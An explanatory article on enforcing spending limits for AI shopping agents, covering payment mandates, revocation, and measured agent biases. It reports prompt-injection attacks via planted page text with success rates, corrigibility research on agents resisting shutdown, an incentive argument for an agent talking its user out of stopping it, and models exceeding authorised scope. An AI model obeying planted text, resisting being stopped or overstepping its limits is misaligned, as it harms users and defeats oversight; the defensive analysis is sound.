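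If the agent reports $115 instead of $95, the service creates a token larger than the order needs but still within her $120 maximum. If the token expires before the shop uses it, the service can release the reservation after confirming with Stripe that it wasn't used.

The service should create a new token for each order. A single $300 token that lasted until the end of the month would work at only one of Ana's shops, and that shop could charge more than $120 at once.

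This arrangement requires more trust in the operator than AP2 does. Stripe sees the limits on the token but not the mandate that Ana approved. If the operator's software requests $950 by mistake, neither Stripe nor the shop has a signed document that would reveal the error.

### Virtual cards

A shop that doesn't accept such tokens may still accept a virtual card, which has its own number, security code and expiry date and works in an ordinary card form. The issuer can limit how much can be charged to the card, and some issuers can restrict it to one seller. When the shop submits the charge, the issuer checks it against these limits and approves or declines it.

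ChatGPT Wallet similarly has the card network create a separate number for an approved purchase. Mastercard also has tokens for agents. According to Legal Context Protocol, these tokens pass through standard card fields, so the shop doesn't have to write new code.

If the agent itself types the card number, a planted sentence could make it enter the number on a different site. Restricting the card to one seller would stop that payment. Without it, a thief could take up to the card's limit, so the card for Ana's shoes should have a limit of $95, not $300.

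A tight limit causes some purchases to fail. If a card has a $95 limit and postage raises the price to $99, the issuer will decline the charge. Some shops charge separately for each parcel, so a single-use card could pay for the first parcel and fail for the second. A card that allows several charges up to a total of $95 would avoid this, though later fees may exceed the limit, as with other cards.

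### What a card payment doesn't show

The issuer usually sees the amount, the currency, and the seller's name, country and type of business. It doesn't see what is in the basket. A $95 payment for running shoes looks the same as a $95 payment to the same shop for a gift card, shoes in the wrong size or two cheaper pairs. The issuer also normally can't tell whether the shoes will go to Ana's home or to a stranger. On a marketplace, the payment may show the marketplace's name, even if the goods come from a seller Ana has never heard of.

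Some business cards do collect itemised data, but shops often send it after the payment, when the issuer can no longer refuse the order.

| | AP2 | Shared Payment Token | Virtual card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the limits | Ana, on a trusted surface | The agent's operator | The issuer, or the company or person that requested the card |
| Who checks the amount | Her wallet | Stripe | The card issuer |
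| Who checks the items | The shop | Neither Stripe nor the card issuer | Nobody on the payment side |
| What the shop needs | Software that reads mandates | Support for Stripe's tokens | An ordinary card form |

The operator can add an item check by having ordinary code read the basket before it requests a token or a card. This works best at shops that publish product numbers and quantities in a standard format, because the code can compare them with Ana's list. At an unfamiliar shop, a model may have to interpret the page, so the check depends on a model that the page could mislead.

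## How limits are narrowed and revoked

A checker tests each order against the mandate in force at that moment, so Ana can change what the agent may buy next by changing the mandate. Suppose the agent has bought a $110 pair of shoes, which leaves $190 of her $300, and she now wants it to spend less or stop buying. How soon the change takes effect depends on how her decision reaches the checkers.

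### Why widening needs more proof than narrowing

If a wallet narrows a limit by mistake, Ana misses a purchase at worst, but if it widens one by mistake, the money may be gone before she notices. The wallet should therefore narrow a limit immediately, even on weak evidence such as a tap on a notification or a request from the agent itself. Before widening a limit, it should require proof that Ana is present and has seen the new figures, such as a fingerprint on the trusted surface.

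Proof of approval has to be fresh, or the agent could reuse an old approval. Dakota, a payments company, offers spending mandates for agents in an early-access service. According to Dakota's *Amend a mandate*, the signature for a change covers the new rule and the number of the version it creates, so nobody can reuse a signature for version 2 to create version 3.

Restarting a stopped agent also counts as widening its limits. Even if Ana can pause the agent with one tap, resuming should require her fingerprint. Otherwise, an agent working in her browser could switch itself back on.

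The wallet still has to recognise who is asking it to stop, because otherwise a stranger could block Ana's shopping. Dakota's *Cancel a mandate (ALPHA)* is much stricter and requires a recognised signer other than the one the mandate binds, even for changes that only reduce what that signer may spend. This prevents a compromised signer from tampering with its own mandate, but if no other signer is available, nobody can cancel it. That may suit a company, but it seems wrong for Ana, who would lose only a minute to a false stop.

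### A smaller mandate beside a larger one

Ana might try to lower the limits by signing a second mandate for $80 per order and $200 in total. If the first mandate is still valid, the agent can present either one, so it can still make every purchase the first allows.

She may even have widened the limit. Under AP2, the checker counts spending separately for each open payment mandate, so the agent would have $190 left under the old one and $200 under the new one, or $390 altogether. Macaroons don't avoid the problem, since a condition added to a copy doesn't bind an agent that kept the original.

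Cancelling the old mandate first solves this but can raise the total the agent is allowed to spend. Dakota used to require customers to cancel a mandate and create a new one, and the new one didn't count earlier spending. If Ana replaced her $300 mandate with a $200 one after the agent had spent $110, the agent could spend $310 in total.

Dakota now adds a new version to the existing mandate. The new version takes effect as soon as it arrives, and earlier spending still counts. For example, if an agent has spent 9,000 of a monthly 10,000 when the limit rises to 20,000, it has 11,000 left. Ana's agent has already spent $110, so cutting her limit to $200 would leave $90. If she cut it to $100, the agent could buy nothing more. Dakota advises developers to warn users about this, because people don't expect a lower limit to stop all payments.

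Dakota always lets a customer remove a shop from the list of payees, but lets them add one only if the whole mandate has a spending ceiling. Without a ceiling, each payee has its own budget, so a longer list raises the total that can be spent even if the individual budgets stay the same. Replacing one payee with another counts as adding, because the new payee's budget is unspent.

If the agent carries its mandate as a signed file, a version number helps only when the checker can identify the latest version. Narrowing a mandate therefore requires a way to revoke the old one.

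### Six ways to revoke a permission

The simplest way to revoke permission is to let it expire. The wallet gives the agent a permit that lasts 15 minutes and renews it automatically until Ana presses "stop". Checkers need only a clock to tell whether a permit has expired. A stop can take up to 15 minutes to take effect, and a 30-day mandate needs 2,880 permits. If the renewal server fails, the agent can't buy anything once its current permit expires.

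With a status check, the checker queries the wallet at every purchase to confirm that the mandate is still in force, so a stop takes effect at the next order. This adds a request to each order. The checker must also refuse the order if it gets no answer, since an attacker could otherwise cut the connection and use a revoked mandate. If the shop is the checker, its queries reveal to the wallet where and when the agent shops. A wallet that is the checker can read its own records instead of sending a request.

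The wallet can also publish a list of revoked mandates for shops to download, as certificate authorities do for website certificates. The IETF's Token Status List gives each token a position in a string of bits, so a million mandates at one bit each take 125 kilobytes before compression. A shop downloads the whole list, so its request doesn't reveal which mandate it is checking. But a shop that refreshes its copy hourly may accept a revoked mandate for up to an hour.

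Another method is to cancel the key the agent uses to sign orders. AP2 lets a technology provider take over the check before signing. If that provider also holds the secret key, it can refuse to sign as soon as Ana objects, and the shops don't need to be told. If the agent has a copy of the key, its signatures still verify, so whoever checks them needs a list of cancelled keys. Cancelling a key also ends every other mandate that names it, such as the one from Ana's employer, unless each mandate has its own key. It doesn't undo a closed mandate that the agent has already signed.

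Cancelling the payment token directly prevents further charges with it. Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* lists "revoked" among the reasons for deactivating a token, alongside expiry and reaching the amount limit. Shops charge these tokens through Stripe, so they don't need their own list of revoked tokens. But while the mandate remains valid, the agent can request another token. The wallet should therefore close the mandate first, then cancel the tokens already issued.

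The last method puts a switch between the agent and the wallet. Computer scientists call this the caretaker pattern and trace it to David Redell's 1974 thesis on protection in operating systems. The caretaker is a small program with two functions:

```
buy(order):  if the switch is on, pass the order to the wallet
             otherwise, refuse it
stop():      turn the switch off
```

The agent gets a reference to `buy` but no direct reference to the wallet, and Ana keeps `stop`. After she calls `stop`, the agent still holds its reference, but every order it sends through it fails. *Capability Myths Demolished* uses this pattern to rebut the claim that nobody can take back a capability once they have handed it out.

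The caretaker also covers sub-agents that Ana doesn't know about, because if her agent passes its reference to a helper, the helper's orders go through the same switch. The drawbacks are that every order depends on one program, and that switching it off doesn't revoke anything the wallet has already sent back through it. A payment token the agent already holds still works until the wallet cancels it or it expires.

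### What AP2 and the IETF drafts provide

AP2 relies mainly on mandates expiring. It also recommends that the shopping agent let the person manage active mandates, and that the agent notify the person even when it acts alone. AP2 does not cover managing mandates on an external trusted surface, such as a separate wallet app.

AP2 defines no message for revoking a mandate. It lists what the wallet and the shop must verify before they accept an order, but the list doesn't include whether the mandate is still in force. Developers can add this check, because an AP2 mandate can carry any field of the credential format it builds on, and that format has a status field. A wallet can also refuse mandates that Ana has revoked, since it receives every payment mandate before it issues a token. But she can't assume that every company that follows AP2 will check for revocation.

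The recommended management screen also belongs to the shopping agent, the only role AP2 expects to contain a model. If pressing "stop" only deletes the app's copy of the mandate, a hijacked agent that saved another copy can keep buying. The screen therefore has to be run by ordinary code, not the model, and send the revocation to the wallet.

*Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts* (Schrock, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF in July 2026, proposes a message that AP2 lacks. The message is a signed statement of what someone has revoked, who revoked it and from what time, and a checker can verify it without a network connection. It identifies the revoked permission by a hash of the action as well as an identifier, so nobody can use the revocation against another permission that reuses the same identifier. The checker accepts only keys that it stored in advance,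 because anyone can create a key and sign "this mandate is revoked". A revocation never expires once it takes effect.

The statement can't show that a mandate is still valid. A shop that has received no revocation can't tell whether one was never issued or just never delivered, and a hijacked agent has reason to withhold the revocation of its own mandate. Schrock therefore requires separate, recent evidence of a permission's status and doesn't accept missing or outdated evidence as proof that the permission is still valid.

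The IETF's August 2026 draft *Agent Principal Binding* distinguishes a fresh message from a current permission. A checker can send the agent a random number to sign, which shows that the reply isn't a recording of an earlier one, but an agent whose mandate Ana revoked an hour ago would still pass that test. To learn whether the permission is current, the checker needs something like a validity window, a status response or a short lease that someone has to reassess. The draft also describes a component that monitors a condition and blocks the next use of a key if the condition fails. A caretaker that held the agent's signing key would work this way.

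### How much the agent can spend after "stop"

Between Ana's tap and the first refusal, the agent may place more orders. Let B be the money it has neither spent nor reserved, c the maximum per order, r the number of orders it can place per minute, and d the delay in minutes. Let P be the total of orders that a checker has already accepted but the shop hasn't yet charged. The most she can still pay under the mandate is:

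```
exposure ≤ min(B, c × r × d) + P
```

If r × d isn't a whole number, it has to be rounded up, because the agent might place one more order. With one order every two minutes and a ten-minute delay, the agent can place five orders, worth at most $600. Ana has only $190 left, so the bound is $190. If she had given the agent a total of $5,000 and it had spent none of it, the bound would be $600.

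| Delay | Orders possible | Bound with $190 left | Bound with $5,000 left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 minutes | 1 | $120 | $120 |
| 10 minutes | 5 | $190 | $600 |
| 1 hour | 30 | $190 | $3,600 |
| 24 hours | 720 | $190 | $5,000 |

These figures leave out P. If the shop hasn't yet charged the first $110, the bound in Ana's case rises from $190 to $300.

A faster stop helps someone with a large budget much more than it helps Ana. Cutting her delay from ten minutes to four makes no difference, because two orders are enough to use up her $190.

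The formula also assumes that a checker enforces the rate. Ana's mandate has no rate limit, so a hijacked agent might place dozens of orders in a minute. Only the remaining budget would limit her loss, which makes a small total useful even when the stop button works quickly.

An order and a revocation can arrive almost together, so the checker has to test the mandate's status and reserve the money in one indivisible step. Schrock sets a similar rule for one type of permission. If the revocation is recorded first, the checker refuses the action. If the action comes first, the revocation affects only later actions. When a system can't tell which came first, it must refuse the action or mark the outcome as unknown. It may not decide from clock times alone, because two servers' clocks can easily differ by a second. It also may not retry the payment, since the first attempt may have gone through.

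### Pending charges, refunds and subscriptions

When someone pays by card, the issuer often places a hold on the money first and the shop collects it later, perhaps when the shoes ship. If Ana revokes the mandate in between, the hold can still turn into a charge. Dakota cancels outstanding payments when it revokes a mandate, but a shop with a valid hold may already have packed the parcel. Ana then has to cancel the order with the shop. Telling her bank may affect who bears a loss, but it doesn't stop the delivery.

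Dakota's published list of card events includes a "force post", in which a seller collects money without a prior authorisation, or hold. It also has a separate status for a partly collected hold, which could happen if a shop sent the shoes this week and the socks next week. The wallet should therefore keep checking for charges after a revocation and show Ana each one.

AP2 adds each approved amount to the running total but gives no rule for subtracting a refund. If she returns the $110 shoes while the mandate is active, it is unclear whether the agent's remaining budget should go back from $190 to $300. Restoring the money keeps her net spending within $300, but it also lets the agent buy more without her approval. A cautious design would treat restoring the money as widening the limit and require her approval first.

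Dakota marks a refund as "returned" once the card network has sent the money back, and a second field shows whether the money has reached the customer's wallet. If the wallet restored the budget as soon as the refund was marked "returned", the agent could spend money that Ana doesn't yet have.

Revoking the mandate doesn't end a subscription the agent has already bought. Suppose one of Ana's shops sells a training plan that is free for the first month and then costs $15 a month. An order for $0 meets all four of her conditions. If the shop obtains a payment method it can charge again, the plan costs $180 over the next twelve months, and those charges don't pass through the agent. A single-order payment token would make the later charges fail, but Ana might still owe the money under the shop's terms, so she should also cancel the plan with the shop.

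### Does the model have to cooperate?

A revocation at the wallet stops payments without the model's help, which is necessary if AP2 is right to treat every model as a potential attacker. If Ana instead types "stop" into the chat, the agent may not read the message until it has finished its current task.

A cooperative agent can still help with the cleanup by emptying the basket, cancelling an order that hasn't shipped and telling Ana which subscriptions it started. She should check its reports against the shops' own records.

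AI safety researchers have studied the harder question of whether an agent would have a reason to accept being stopped. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues consider an agent that chooses the actions with the highest expected score. Being switched off usually lowers that score, so the agent has a reason to stop people from pressing its shutdown button. The researchers want an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't prevent or cause the press, and builds only helpers that shut down too.

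One proposal in the paper, utility indifference, adjusts the agent's score so that it expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. The agent then has no reason to press the button or prevent anyone from pressing it, but it also has no reason to keep the button working, so it might build a helper that ignores the button. None of the proposals in the paper met all of the requirements.

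*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, looks for a reason an agent would want a human to control its off switch. A robot that doesn't know how much a human values an action can take the action at once, switch itself off, or let the human decide. If the human always decides correctly, deferring is at least as good as either alternative, because the human blocks the bad actions and allows the good ones.

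Suppose Ana's agent estimates a 60% chance that a pair of shoes is worth $40 more to her than it costs, and a 40% chance that it is worth $30 less than it costs.

- If the agent buys at once, the expected gain is 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 30 = $12.
- If it does nothing, the gain is $0.
- If it lets Ana decide and she is always right, the gain is 0.6 × 40 = $24.

If Ana chooses wrongly with probability e, the value of letting her decide falls to 24 − 36e. Once she is wrong more than a third of the time, an agent designed only to maximize her gain does better by buying without asking. An agent that is certain of her wishes also gains nothing by deferring to her. Whether an agent accepts the switch therefore depends on how uncertain it is about her wishes and how reliable it estimates her judgement to be.

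Once Ana presses the button, the wallet refuses payments even if the agent is certain she is wrong, and she doesn't have to explain herself. But the wallet controls only payments that pass through it, and Ana has to press the button first, so the agent's incentives still matter. An agent with a reason to avoid being stopped could try to talk her out of pressing the button, for example by promising a price drop tomorrow, or look for a card saved at a shop.

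### Could a deadline make the agent spend early?

Ana keeps whatever money her agent doesn't spend, so the agent loses nothing by spending less than its limit unless its training or instructions reward completed purchases. An office that loses its unspent budget at the end of the year, by contrast, has a reason to spend it before then.

Suppose the shoes Ana wants cost $95 today, and the agent predicts that they will cost $80 next week. It also estimates a 20% chance that Ana will revoke the mandate before then. If the agent gets one point for buying shoes and nothing otherwise, buying today earns one point and waiting earns 0.8 on average, so it buys today and Ana probably pays $15 too much. An agent acting in Ana's interests would have another reason to wait, because if she revokes the mandate, she may no longer want the shoes.

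This is an argument about incentives and doesn't show that current shopping agents behave this way. Some haste near a deadline is reasonable. On the last day of the month, an agent that has found the right shoes for $95 should probably stop waiting for a better price. But the argument suggests a drawback to short expiry. A one-hour mandate reduces what a hijacked agent can spend after a stop, but it also gives an eager agent less time to compare prices.

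Ana can tell the agent that buying no shoes is an acceptable result, although nothing enforces that instruction. The wallet could also release her $300 in weekly portions of $75. This would prevent the agent from spending it all on the first day, but a $95 pair of shoes would have to wait until the second week.

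## What the limits stop and what they leave to the agent

Ana's wallet rejects a $139 order, and after she presses "stop" it rejects every order. Until then, it accepts any order that meets her conditions, including a $115 pair of shoes when the same pair costs $95 on the next line of the page. How well the mandate protects her depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and whether those mistakes break a limit.

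### How often planted text takes over an agent

Spending limits help most against prompt injection. If planted text takes control of the model, the wallet still caps Ana's direct loss at $300, whereas a budget stated only in the chat fails because it relies on the model to enforce it. How much this helps her depends on how often such attacks succeed, and published rates range from 0% to 92%.

Much of that spread comes from how the tests are designed. Anthropic tests its browser agents with an adaptive attacker that gets 100 attempts in each environment, and counts the share of attacks that succeed. Gray Swan, a security firm, reports how often at least one of several attempts succeeds, which gives much higher figures.

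| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Anthropic's browser test | 8.0% against the model alone, 1.4% with improved safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Agent that operates a computer screen | 17.8% after one attempt, 78.6% after 200; 57.1% after 200 with safeguards |
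| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Gray Swan, general test | 5.5% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan, general test | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Anthropic's browser test, 129 scenarios | 0% |

The 2025 figures come from Anthropic and The Decoder. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* also reports rates of up to 92% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. VentureBeat reported the February results. If each attempt on the screen-operating agent had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have reached 78.6% after eight attempts. It took up to 200, so attacks must have failed repeatedly in some test cases and succeeded early in others. Making many attempts on the open web takes little effort. An agent that compares 20 pairs of shoes reads text from up to 20 sellers, and one planted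 sentence can reach every agent that visits the page.

The July results are a large improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 lists resistance to prompt injection as the model's largest gain in agent safety, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported the 0% figure. A month earlier, VentureBeat's headline figure for Anthropic's browser agent, before its safeguards engaged, was 31%.

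Attacks succeeded in none of the 129 scenarios, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of what Ana's agent will meet, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence). They aren't a random sample, because attackers can study a model after its release and write new text for it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used automated attackers to find weaknesses in its browser agent before criminals did. OpenAI also called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully solved", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says prompt injection attacks are a serious threat for AI browsers*.

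Few developers publish comparable numbers, so Ana can't use these to choose between products. VentureBeat compared the safety documents available in June. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks and covered only the model's connections to other services. Google had published no prompt-injection results for Gemini 3.

A spending limit can't prevent an attack that stops the agent from buying something Ana wants, because the agent spends nothing. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, includes a case in which a malicious product review leads the agent to drop a purchase the user wanted. A rival seller could profit from such an attack. The benchmark counts the attack as successful only if the agent empties the cart or cancels the item, not if it just recommends doing so.

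### A budget in the prompt and a budget in the wallet

Recent models mostly respect a budget in the prompt when nobody is attacking them. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES and gave agents choices in which only one product fitted a stated budget. They ran 50 trials for each type of task and product category, shuffling the products each time. Older models made mistakes, but Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash made almost none.

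Models are less dependable when a rule requires judgement or when somebody tries to bypass it. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) instructed three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous computer operation. Each model judged 150 cases five times. Together they allowed 78.1% of the dangerous operations, and 94.7% of the attempts to bypass the rule succeeded. One model treated the words "please execute this" as approval and allowed every dangerous operation. The other two asked for confirmation even before legitimate deletions in the user's own workspace.

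Repeated runs of the same case also agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model, even at a setting meant to minimise randomness. Jing tested operating-system commands, not purchases, and "dangerous" is vaguer than "$120", so models should follow a budget in the prompt more reliably than this. The paper has a single author and hasn't yet been peer reviewed.

Recent models have sometimes exceeded their authorised scope even without an attacker. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult or impossible tasks without production safeguards, the model did so in 48% of cases.

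Suppose planted text takes over Ana's agent on one shopping trip in 50, and the attacker spends everything available. If her budget is only in the prompt, the attacker can spend $5,000, so the average loss per trip is 0.02 × $5,000 = $100. If her wallet enforces a $300 limit, the average loss is 0.02 × $300 = $6. A better model that cut the risk to one trip in 5,000 would lower these averages to $1 and 6 cents, and the wallet limit would still reduce the average loss by 94%.

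### The case for trained obedience

If models fail rarely enough, though, an enforced limit hardly seems worth the trouble, and developers can point to evidence that models are becoming that reliable. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, never went beyond the authorised target in the test that Sol failed so often. Its safety overview also describes Astra as significantly more resistant to attempts to talk it out of its rules, including over longer tasks. When Anthropic monitored Opus 5 inside the company, it found attempts to get round restrictions or use a service illegitimately in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked, and those attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task.

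An obedient model also protects Ana in ways a checker can't. It can avoid buying a gift card she wouldn't want and detect a charity donation added to her basket. It works at shops that accept only ordinary cards, and it doesn't reject a good $121 pair for being one dollar over her limit. If the agent reliably did what she meant, her wallet would never need to block a purchase.

But Ana would be relying on developers' tests of their own products, and on behaviour that can change with the next update. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model switched from favouring products in the bottom row of the page to favouring those in the top row. Her $300 limit stays the same whichever model reads the page. The wallet should therefore enforce every limit that can be written as a number, a shop or a date, and she should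 choose the most reliable model she can find for the rest.

### What agents pick from a shop page

The limits leave a large part of shopping to the agent. In their main experiment, Allouah and colleagues showed agents a page with eight products in two rows of four. The products came from real Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The researchers told the agent that the customer had no particular requirements and asked it to choose one product for a typical person.

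For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They randomized the positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and the badges "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and "Only X Remaining", so they could measure how much each feature changed the choice. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

They analysed the choices with a conditional logit model, which gives each product j a score U_j and estimates the probability that the agent picks it:

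```
P(j) = exp(U_j) / [exp(U_1) + ... + exp(U_8)]
```

A product's score depends on its position, badges, rating, reviews and the logarithm of its price. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.224 to the score. If eight identical products filled the page, Claude Sonnet 4 would pick the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time and the one in the middle of the top row about five times as often. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the first column instead, so the best position for a product depends on the agent.

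The same estimates show how much more a seller could charge for a product with a given feature without making it less likely to be chosen. If the feature adds a to the score and the price coefficient is −b, the seller can multiply the price by exp(a/b). For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge has a = 1.060 and b = 1.623, so the seller could charge exp(0.653) = 1.92 times as much, or 92% more.

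| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move from the second row to the first | roughly double | roughly double | +17% |
| Gain the "Overall Pick" badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Raise the average rating by 0.1 | about a third more | +67% | about a quarter more |
| Double the number of reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |

By these figures, Claude Sonnet 4 would be as likely to pick a pair of shoes at $115 with the badge as the same pair at $60 without it. Both prices are within Ana's limit. Some of this may be sensible, since a badge or a good rating can indicate quality, but a shopper learns little about identical products from which one is in the top row. "Sponsored" badges lowered a product's chance of being picked from 10% to about 8% or 9%.

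Agents also sometimes failed to choose the best of several otherwise identical products. GPT-4.1 missed a slightly cheaper product about 9% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 missed one rated 0.1 higher in 28.7% of trials. Agents made fewer mistakes when the differences were larger.

Telling the agent to ignore position hardly helped. Also telling it to prioritise price made it more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge, but some of the position effect remained. The effects also persisted when the agents received a plain data list instead of a page with images, so a shop wouldn't remove them by serving agents through a direct connection.

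The experiment leaves out much of real shopping. Agents couldn't open product pages or visit a second shop, and the prompt gave them little information. All three models date from 2025. People also favour top positions and badges. Allouah and colleagues didn't test human shoppers on the same pages, but they note that the agents' sensitivity to price was broadly similar to published estimates for people.

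### What a sentence from the seller is worth

Sellers can change a product's description more easily than its position. Allouah and colleagues also had an AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agents, without inventing features. They compared 200 choices before the change with 200 after it. The product's share of choices rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The change wasn't statistically significant in three-quarters of the pairings of model and product category, but one phone cover gained 23.6 points.

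Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured such influence in money. They gave an agent a choice between two pairs of headphones or two coffee machines, matched on price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence, such as "Recommended by audio experts", to one of the two products. Then they raised that product's price in steps, up to 26%, until the agent chose it only half the time. They call this price increase the sentence's price-equivalent.

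The method separates sentences that look equally strong in a simpler test. Across 113,472 trials with seven models, six kinds of wording each won at least 95% of choices when the prices were equal, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On a $95 pair of shoes, that range would be about $1.50 to $20 extra, and an order at $115 would still pass Ana's checker.

Buecheler and colleagues controlled for position by placing the sentence on each product, in each slot, equally often. They don't claim that every premium is irrational, because a best-seller claim may be useful to the agent if it is true. But some of their sentences only rephrased a fact. Agents paid one of the largest premiums for "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which means the same thing. Most of the models were older, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so newer agents may pay different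 premiums.

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) argues that agents' biases are easier to exploit than people's because agents show them uniformly and consistently. If a seller finds a sentence that works on Ana's agent, it will probably work on thousands of others that run the same model.

### When sellers have agents too

Agents may also have to deal with sellers' agents. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to study this in *Magentic Marketplace*. Assistant agents looked for restaurants or building contractors for invented customers, and the sellers' service agents answered questions and proposed orders. The larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating.

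The researchers scored each purchase as V × F − P. V is the value of meeting the customer's need, set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and P is the price. Shoes in the wrong size would score −95 for Ana if she couldn't return them, even though the purchase is within every limit in her mandate.

The agents can shop well if they get a good shortlist. When a perfect search supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary text search, the commercial models still did better than they would have by picking the cheapest business with the right items on its menu.

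When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the customers' total score fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may have hurt its result. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned.

The agents also tended to take the first offer, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases and the third almost never. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although GPT-4.1's preference in the contractor market was milder, at 60% against 13.3%. In such a market, a shop would gain more from a faster server than from a lower price. Ana's agent would stop at the first acceptable pair under $120.

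Position in the search results mattered much less in Magentic Marketplace than in ACES, where agents strongly preferred certain positions. In Magentic Marketplace, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among three identical businesses. The tasks also differed, since ACES had agents choose from a full page of products and Magentic Marketplace let them ask questions before buying.

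Businesses in the simulation also used false credentials, invented claims of popularity, stoked fear of competitors and attempted prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two smaller open models often sent every payment to the dishonest business after a prompt injection, and false credentials and popularity claims also worked on the smaller models. A spending limit would cap these losses but wouldn't redirect the money to an honest business.

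The agent's own provider may also have something to sell. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people, in which a conversational assistant promoted randomly chosen e-books as sponsored products. People picked the sponsored books far more often than when a search page displayed them prominently. But the experiments don't show that the assistant's steering left people with books they valued less. When the researchers offered $1 in place of the book, those whom the assistant had persuaded weren't significantly less willing to keep it.

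### Preferences that Ana didn't mention

Good value also depends on what Ana needs. *EComAgentBench* (2026) tested agents on 662 shopping tasks in which some requirements appeared in the request and others only in the customer's profile or in answers to questions. It reports that agents met the requirements in the request more often than the others. Almost every model read the profile, so the difficulty was in using the information. Ana's agent may read in her profile that she has wide feet and still buy a narrow shoe.

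Asking more questions didn't solve this. Agents that asked early usually finished but did no better on the hidden requirements. Agents that searched more deeply checked more details but sometimes ran out of their 100 allowed steps, so Claude Opus finished only 84.6% of tasks. Ana would do better to put her shoe width in the request or approve a list of specific shoe models.

### Add-ons, refund terms and personal data

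Shops can also use dark patterns, which are page designs that push visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. A common one is a pre-ticked box that adds insurance to the basket. If the insurance adds $12 to a $95 order, Ana's wallet accepts the $107 total.

In *DECEPTICON* (2025), dark patterns steered agents more than 70% of the time, compared with 31% to 33% for 200 people who hadn't been warned about them. Larger models and models that reasoned longer were more susceptible, perhaps because they follow a page's instructions more thoroughly. *SusBench* (2025) added nine common types of deceptive design to 55 real websites and tested five agents. Its results suggest that some designs work better on one agent than on another, so the 70% figure may not apply to Ana's agent.

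Models can also turn down a bad offer. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which has agents run a simulated business, includes a supplier that demands a ¥1,000 membership fee before it accepts any order. GPT-5.5 declined every time, and almost no model paid. The supplier stated the fee openly, and the agent could learn with one message that the promised discount never came. A small pre-ticked charge is harder to notice, and so is a box that turns a single $20 order for socks into a monthly one.

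Refund terms can matter more than price. If Ana's agent saves $10 by choosing a final-sale pair and the pair doesn't fit, she loses all $85. She could add "refundable" as a limit, but a checker can enforce it only if the shop states its terms precisely. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) tests shops for this. Its example is a return flight for at most $200 that the customer can cancel within 24 hours for a full refund. The agent needs permission to read the shop's pages, and the pages must state the total and the refund terms clearly enough to compare with the instruction. If they don't, a strict checker has to refuse a ticket that may well be refundable.

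The agent can disclose personal data before it spends any money. It may enter Ana's phone number in a discount form, or tell a shop's chatbot that she has a knee injury and would pay up to $120. A shop that knows her maximum has little reason to offer her $95. A spending limit doesn't prevent any of this, because the checker examines only orders. AP2 sends her payment limits to the wallet rather than the shop, but the agent can still reveal them in conversation.

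### Separating the proposal from the approval

Several designs check the model's proposed actions before carrying them out. Jing's design follows the accounting rule of separation of duties, under which nobody approves their own request. One component drafts an action, a policy gate decides whether to allow it, a third component carries it out and a fourth reviews the log. The gate is ordinary software with 17 rules, so its decision on a given action doesn't depend on which model proposed it.

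Jing tested eight versions on 313 cases that included ordinary work, dangerous commands and attempts to change an action after its approval. The full system reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 98.3% without controls to 7.7%. Much of the protection came from the operating system's sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach even after the gate has approved it. When the gate ran without the sandbox, 30.8% of attacks succeeded.

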